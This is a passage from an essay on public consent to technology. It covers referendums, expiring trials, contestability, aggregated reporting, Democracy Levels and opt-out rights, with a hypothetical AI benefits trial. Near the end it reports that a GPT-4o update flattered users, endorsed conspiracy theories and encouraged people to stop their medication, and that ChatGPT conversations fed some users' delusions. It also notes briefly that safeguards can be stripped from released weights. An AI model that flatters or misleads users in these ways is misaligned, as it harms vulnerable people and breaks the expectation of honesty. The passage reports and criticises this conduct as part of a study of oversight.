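In most of these cases, somebody had to decide by a certain date. Zwentendorf's owners needed permission to load the fuel and start the plant, and Paris's contracts with the scooter companies were about to expire. In England, the results set the date because every pupil received them on the same morning. If the same algorithm had lowered grades one pupil at a time over several years, each family would probably have blamed bad luck.

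There was also a body with the power to carry out the decision. In Gothenburg, that body disagreed with the public. The city's voters had a set date and a clear question, and they rejected a congestion charge that officials could have switched off, but politicians kept it. Ohioans who wanted to ban large data centres across their state did not get a vote, because they failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed.

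In most refusals, people withheld something physical, such as a site, a field or a stretch of pavement. People with no influence over a company may still have influence over the land it needs. The exam algorithm is an exception because it existed only as software, but the government could still make its output worthless by refusing to recognize it.

Finally, refusing was practical because people already had alternatives. England reversed course in four days largely because the teachers' estimates were already on file. European farmers kept planting their usual seeds. Rejecting the Zwentendorf plant cost by far the most money, but it didn't cause power shortages because Austrians were already managing without its electricity. If the plant had been running for ten years and heating a city, the vote might have gone the other way.

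These refusals all succeeded, or at least won their votes, so they can't show that the four conditions are enough. They also moved much of the technology elsewhere instead of ending it. Austria trades electricity with neighbours that have nuclear plants, Europe buys GM soya from the Americas, and a data centre that one town rejects may be built in the next county.

### Could a public refuse a general AI model?

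Suppose most people in a country decide they don't want a new general-purpose AI model that writes letters, gives medical advice and runs as an agent. Its developer plans to release it worldwide next month.

A model's launch is a moment of decision, but the company sets the date, and the public may hear of it only on the day. Models also change after launch, and successors often arrive within months, so a referendum that took a year to organise might be about a product nobody uses any more. Voters could instead decide about a class of models, such as all those above some level of ability. That decision would last longer, but voters would have to judge systems that don't exist yet.

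No single institution can decide for the whole world, but a few have wide influence. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until its changes satisfied the regulator. Some Italians got around the block with software that hides a user's location. The American government went further in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. A government can therefore stop a powerful model if the model runs on its maker's computers and the government has power over the maker. The public did not vote in either case, and people outside the United States had no say over the American officials whose decision affected them as much as it did Americans.

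The public can physically refuse AI by blocking data centres. One town's refusal has no noticeable effect on a model that can run in hundreds of other places, and chatbots worked just as well in Wilmington the day after the vote. Many refusals together could matter more. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of the country's planned capacity. Texas's governor-elect campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state had new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Restrictions on that scale could slow the arrival of more powerful models or make them more expensive, but they don't distinguish between a model that designs medicines and one that helps fraudsters, and they leave existing data centres running.

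Refusing a model is easiest before launch, for the reasons Collingridge gave, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and customers could presumably switch to other models, so it is weak evidence of how disruptive giving up general AI altogether would be.

Publics are much better placed to refuse particular uses of a technology than the technology itself. A city can keep a model out of its police force, a school system can keep it out of classrooms, and a government can refuse to let it grade exams or decide benefit claims. In each case, an identifiable body can make the decision, and there is usually an older way of working to return to. San Francisco's ban limited what the city could do with facial recognition, though it did not stop anyone from developing it.

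No public has yet been offered a vote on whether a company may release a general AI model. The lack of a refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of acceptance than a city's vote to keep rental scooters would be.

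## What would make later approval count?

Later approval comes closest to authorisation when people give it in a vote that can still end the deployment, as in Stockholm's referendum on its congestion charge. Other authorities could copy this by permitting a technology for a fixed period, after which it stops unless a binding vote renews it.

### Why the default matters

Councils and parliaments often fail to decide things because they run out of time or nobody wants to reopen a quarrel. If a deployment continues until they vote to end it, inaction keeps it going, and its opponents have to do the organising. Making it end by default unless they vote to keep it would require its supporters to make the case instead.

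In Austin, Texas, a police trial of automated licence plate readers ended by default. The city council had allowed the readers, which check passing cars against lists of wanted vehicles, for one year from March 2024. Community Impact's *Austin police license plate readers get temporary extension ahead of audit* (2025) reports that the trial could not run any longer without the council's approval. One day before it expired, the council extended it by three months so that an audit could finish. According to The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025), the data led to 165 arrests, but the auditors found that the cameras could share information with outside agencies, including immigration enforcement.

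Austin's city council was due to vote on 5 June 2025 on continuing the police licence plate reader programme indefinitely. Two days earlier, dozens of people came to City Hall to oppose it, and the city manager withdrew the item. Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025) reports that he still trusted the police to use the cameras responsibly, and that they would stop using them at the end of the month. The trial ended without a council vote because it needed one to continue. If it had continued by default, withdrawing the item would have left the cameras running.

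Approval is also less likely to be rationalisation if people have a real chance to refuse. Laurin's 2012 experiment suggests this, because people in it warmed to a restriction only if they thought it was certain. Voters who can end a deployment may even judge it too harshly.

Status quo bias is harder to remove, because people get used to a system that has run for a year, even if it has a legal expiry date. By a rough estimate from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, a system that voters see as the status quo could win a majority in a vote on whether to keep it even if only 40% would choose it on neutral terms. If voters see it as the new option, 60% would have to choose it on neutral terms. Switching the system off for some weeks before the vote, as Stockholm did, might bring the threshold closer to 50%.

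### A city tries an AI system for benefit claims

Suppose a city with 300,000 voters receives 20,000 claims for housing benefit a year. The council wants to try an AI system that decides whether to grant each claim, and it sets these terms:

- *Duration.* The trial lasts 12 months.
- *Published measures.* The city will report waiting times and wrongful refusals, both overall and for particular groups of claimants. A random half of the claims goes to the system and the other half to staff, and independent auditors re-check every refusal.
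- *Off-switch.* The city's ombudsman can stop the system at any time. The city keeps its staff, and it can leave the contract without a penalty.
- *Electorate.* All adult residents can vote, and the city also counts claimants' votes separately.
- *Vote.* The system goes off for six weeks before the vote. A "yes" permits this version for three years. If residents vote "no", or the vote never takes place, the system stays off.

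At the end of the year, the city publishes these results:

| | AI system | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average wait | 9 days | 31 days |
| Wrongful refusals | 300 (3%) | 400 (4%) |
| Wrongful refusals among 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings | 140 (7%) | 80 (4%) |

The system is faster and makes fewer mistakes overall, but it wrongly refuses far more people with irregular earnings, such as delivery drivers. If the city had published only the totals, voters would not have known this.

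Suppose 100,000 residents vote and 60% say yes, but only 45% of the 8,000 claimants among them do. The result depends on a rule that the council should have set before the trial. If a citywide majority is enough, people who will never claim housing benefit have outvoted the people who do. If the system also needs a majority of claimants, it lapses, although most claimants would have had quicker and more accurate decisions. The council could then propose a narrower system that leaves irregular earnings to staff, and hold another vote.

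A "yes" under these terms would authorise the next three years. It would not mean that a driver whom the system wrongly refused during the trial had consented. The authority for the trial comes from the council's decision to hold it. So a trial still needs permission beforehand, but for something much smaller than full deployment.

Amsterdam carried out part of this plan with Smart Check, an algorithm that picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points, an employee checked its selections, and the city would decide after the pilot whether the method was better for residents. Early tests showed bias, so the city revised the algorithm. According to a summary of a press investigation from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, and the city scrapped the system.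 Residents didn't vote on it. Officials ended the trial because of what they measured, which is encouraging, but residents had to rely on them to do so.

### Trials that don't end

People who oppose a technology have reason to fear that a trial will create the acceptance it is supposed to test. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net calls this the "strategy of small steps". Its example is software that scans surveillance footage for things such as abandoned objects and intruders. A French law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed the police, transport operators and some other services to try the software until 31 March 2025.

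The trial produced little evidence. The French Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) reports that these services used the software 47 times, with about 800 cameras, and that its alerts led to one intervention by the Paris police and seven by the national railway. The senators thought the results were too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the software, and recommended a longer trial. A first attempt to extend it failed in April 2025 because, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Constitutional Council found that the extension was unrelated to the transport bill it had been added to. Parliament later extended the trial to 2027, and then in 2026 to 2030. The latest law also lets the authorities use the software around buildings that are permanently at risk, for renewable periods of up to three months.

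The senators had fair reasons for wanting a second trial. There were so many officers on the streets during the Olympics that the software had little to add, and most of the other events lasted only two or three days. The senators praised the trial as a real experiment rather than a step towards permanent use, and an independent committee had found that it did not violate civil liberties. But the committee also found that the authorities had told the public too little and held no public meetings. By 2030, people may have lived with the software for seven years without noticing that it was being tested.

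Parliament authorised each extension of the French trial, so the deployment had permission. But making withdrawal the default does little if inconclusive results lead to renewal. A city could allow only one extension and announce beforehand that unclear results will count as failure. It would sometimes lose a useful system, but the supplier could apply again with better evidence.

Some harms are too large to risk in a trial. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe. A one-year trial carries that full risk, and voters would learn almost nothing from a quiet year, since there was a 99% chance of one anyway. Defenders of gradual release are right that starting small limits harms that grow with the number of users, such as wrongly refused claims, but it doesn't limit a harm that a single user can cause.

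### Challenging a company's decision

Most AI products have no expiry date, so several proposals aim to give the public some power over them while they are running. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply the idea of contestability to AI companies. They argue that people need to be able to challenge corporate decisions together, and that this has three requirements:

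1. People can organise around a shared complaint.
2. Power over the company's decisions is divided, so that some people inside or outside it can check others. In a drug company, for example, the chief executive might have to sign off before a production manager can overrule quality control.
3. People can get information that doesn't come from the company.

Cohen and Suzor's example of successful pressure is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an automated and unlawful method to claim debts from welfare recipients. It took a combination of complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, class actions and several official inquiries to expose the scheme, which is why they want many channels for pressure. The case is also a discouraging precedent, because people had to fight the scheme after receiving its demands.

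Any organised group could in principle start such a challenge, but whether the result binds a company depends on the law. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that courts can intervene only where there are legal limits to enforce. Companies have tried some internal checks, with poor results. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned en masse after the company failed to consult them about armed drones for schools. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, then reinstated him after staff and investors objected. Cohen and Suzor attribute this partly to the board's failure to explain itself. The episode also shows that staff and investors, not the public, had leverage over the company. Cohen and Suzor's remedies include protecting people who serve as internal checks from arbitrary dismissal.

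### Adding up individual reports

Reporting a bad experience takes much less effort than organising a campaign. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report problems to an administrator, who looks for patterns in the reports and acts if certain patterns appear.

Dai and colleagues take as their model the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped researchers establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men. They contrast it with a US database of consumer complaints about banks. The agency that runs the database passes each complaint to the bank involved, and they know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from looking at the complaints together. In the invented city, a delivery driver whose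 claim the system refused might blame bad luck, but a hundred similar reports would be hard to dismiss.

Dai and colleagues connect reporting with consent by arguing that the consent of the governed must last as long as a government rules, and that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability "to revoke consent". Continuing consent suits AI better than a single act of approval, because the product people approved of last year may behave differently now.

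However, reporting a problem doesn't by itself revoke consent. If the company collects the reports, it can act on them quickly or ignore them. An outside body may be more willing to act, but unless the law gives it more power, it can only publicize the problem or threaten legal action. Dai and colleagues found no reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI as of June 2026. Reports could serve as a way to withdraw consent if a regulator suspended a system after verifying a set number of serious reports and kept it suspended until a vote. Even then, a lack of reports from people who don't know about the system wouldn't show consent.

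Informal reporting has worked at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable action. Dai and colleagues suspect that Twitter's likes and reposts showed more clearly how many people shared a complaint, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

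### Who starts the process, and does it bind?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades arrangements by how much power a company or government hands over, and calls the grades Democracy Levels.

| Level | What the public process does | Who starts it | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| 1 | Gives advice | The organisation, when it likes | No |
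| 2 | Produces a decision ready to carry out | The organisation | Yes, unless it uses a veto or amendment procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Decides | The organisation | Yes, if the decision is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| 4 | Decides | It starts automatically when a set condition is met | Yes |
| 5 | Decides, and also sets the rules for future decisions | The democratic system itself | Yes |

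Level 3 may not be enough for authorisation, because the organisation can choose to ask only when it expects a "yes". Level 4 removes that choice. For example, an assembly might meet whenever a company plans to deploy a new model. The invented city's vote is also at level 4, because the end of the trial triggers it.

AI companies have mostly stayed at level 1. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its model, Claude. It trained a research model on an edited version of the results, and one clause went into the training of a model that it released. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, reaches level 4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding. Its advice on wider policy isn't binding, and Meta did not design it to represent the public. (Two of the paper's contributors worked at Meta.)

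Meta has also held forums that resemble citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2024. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals for AI agents. They wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they carry out. Stanford's account doesn't describe any change that Meta made in response.

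The forum changed the participants, though. In several countries they came to think more highly of AI's benefits, and in Turkey the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. However, fewer participants agreed afterwards that AI would make people less lonely. They probably learned something, but a company that holds such a forum may end up with more favourable customers whether or not it follows their advice.

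This is one reason to worry that companies will use consultation as cover. Cohen and Suzor point out that companies usually choose the questions and decide which recommendations are feasible, so they can leave out anything that threatens their commercial plans. Consultation can also make people feel better about decisions they opposed. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, showed 181 people decisions on workplace policies that went against their stated preferences. Those who first used a tool to explore other participants' experiences saw the decisions as more legitimate. Every democracy needs people to accept losing a fair vote, and Fulay and colleagues want to help them do so. But a company that had already made up its mind could use the same tool to make its decision seem more legitimate without giving anyone a say.

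Ovadya and colleagues reply that the levels make such exaggeration easier to expose, because people can ask a company that says it shares power which decisions bind it. To the objection that regulation should be left to governments, they reply that companies can act faster and that their products reach countries a national law does not cover.

A vote in one city or nation can't give consent for people elsewhere. Austin's cameras also scanned visiting drivers, who had no vote for its council. An assembly chosen by lottery from many countries could at least include people whom a national parliament leaves out. But being typical of a population doesn't give an assembly permission to decide for it, so the assembly would still need some authority from the people it was meant to represent. Ovadya and colleagues include public acceptance of the process among their criteria, but nobody has yet shown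 how to obtain it worldwide.

They would put only some decisions to an assembly. They think the case is strongest when a decision affects third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost.

### Opting out and reaching a human

A right to opt out lets people refuse for themselves without stopping anyone else. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. The affected person invokes the right, and it binds the organisation in that person's case. There are exceptions, though in some of them the person can still insist that a human reconsider. Cohen and Suzor object that such rights deal with one decision at a time and leave the system in place.

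The ability to opt out can also make people's use of a system better evidence of consent. If claimants in the invented city know they can choose a human who is just as quick, those who stay with the system have made a real choice. But staff there take 31 days and the system takes 9. A woman who is behind on her rent can't wait another 22 days, so her use of the system shows little about what she thinks of it. The city could hire enough staff to make both routes equally fast, but it would lose some of the savings.

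Having a person check an algorithm's results is different from offering people a human assessment instead. In Amsterdam, an employee looked at the applications that Smart Check had flagged, but by then the flag had already put those applicants under suspicion.

### Three kinds of deployment

How much later approval can count for depends on what would happen if people refused.

A local service that needs a permit is the easiest to reverse. Austin could set a date for turning its cameras off, and its police could go back to working without them. The city couldn't take back information that other agencies had already copied, but most of the decision would still be open when people voted. A trial that ends unless it is approved can therefore lead to real authorisation.

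A hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers, can be even quicker to withdraw, as OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update showed. But the company decides whether to withdraw it. Later approval could amount to authorisation if a public body had the power to order a withdrawal and had to decide by a fixed date whether to use it. Withdrawal can also hurt people. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the public should perhaps have a say before a company greatly alters a model that many users have come to depend on, economically or emotionally. More users will come to depend on a model the longer its trial lasts.

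Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the hardest kind of deployment to reverse, because the company can't recall the copies. Defenders of open release see this as an advantage, because researchers can examine the model and no company or government can take it away from its users. That may be a good reason to release the weights, but a later vote could not authorise the release, because a "no" would come too late to prevent it.

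Any trial of such a model would therefore have to come before the company releases the weights. The company could host the model for a year, publish what happened, and release the weights only after a favourable vote. Even then, voters would not have seen everything they were permitting, because people with the weights can remove the hosted version's safeguards.
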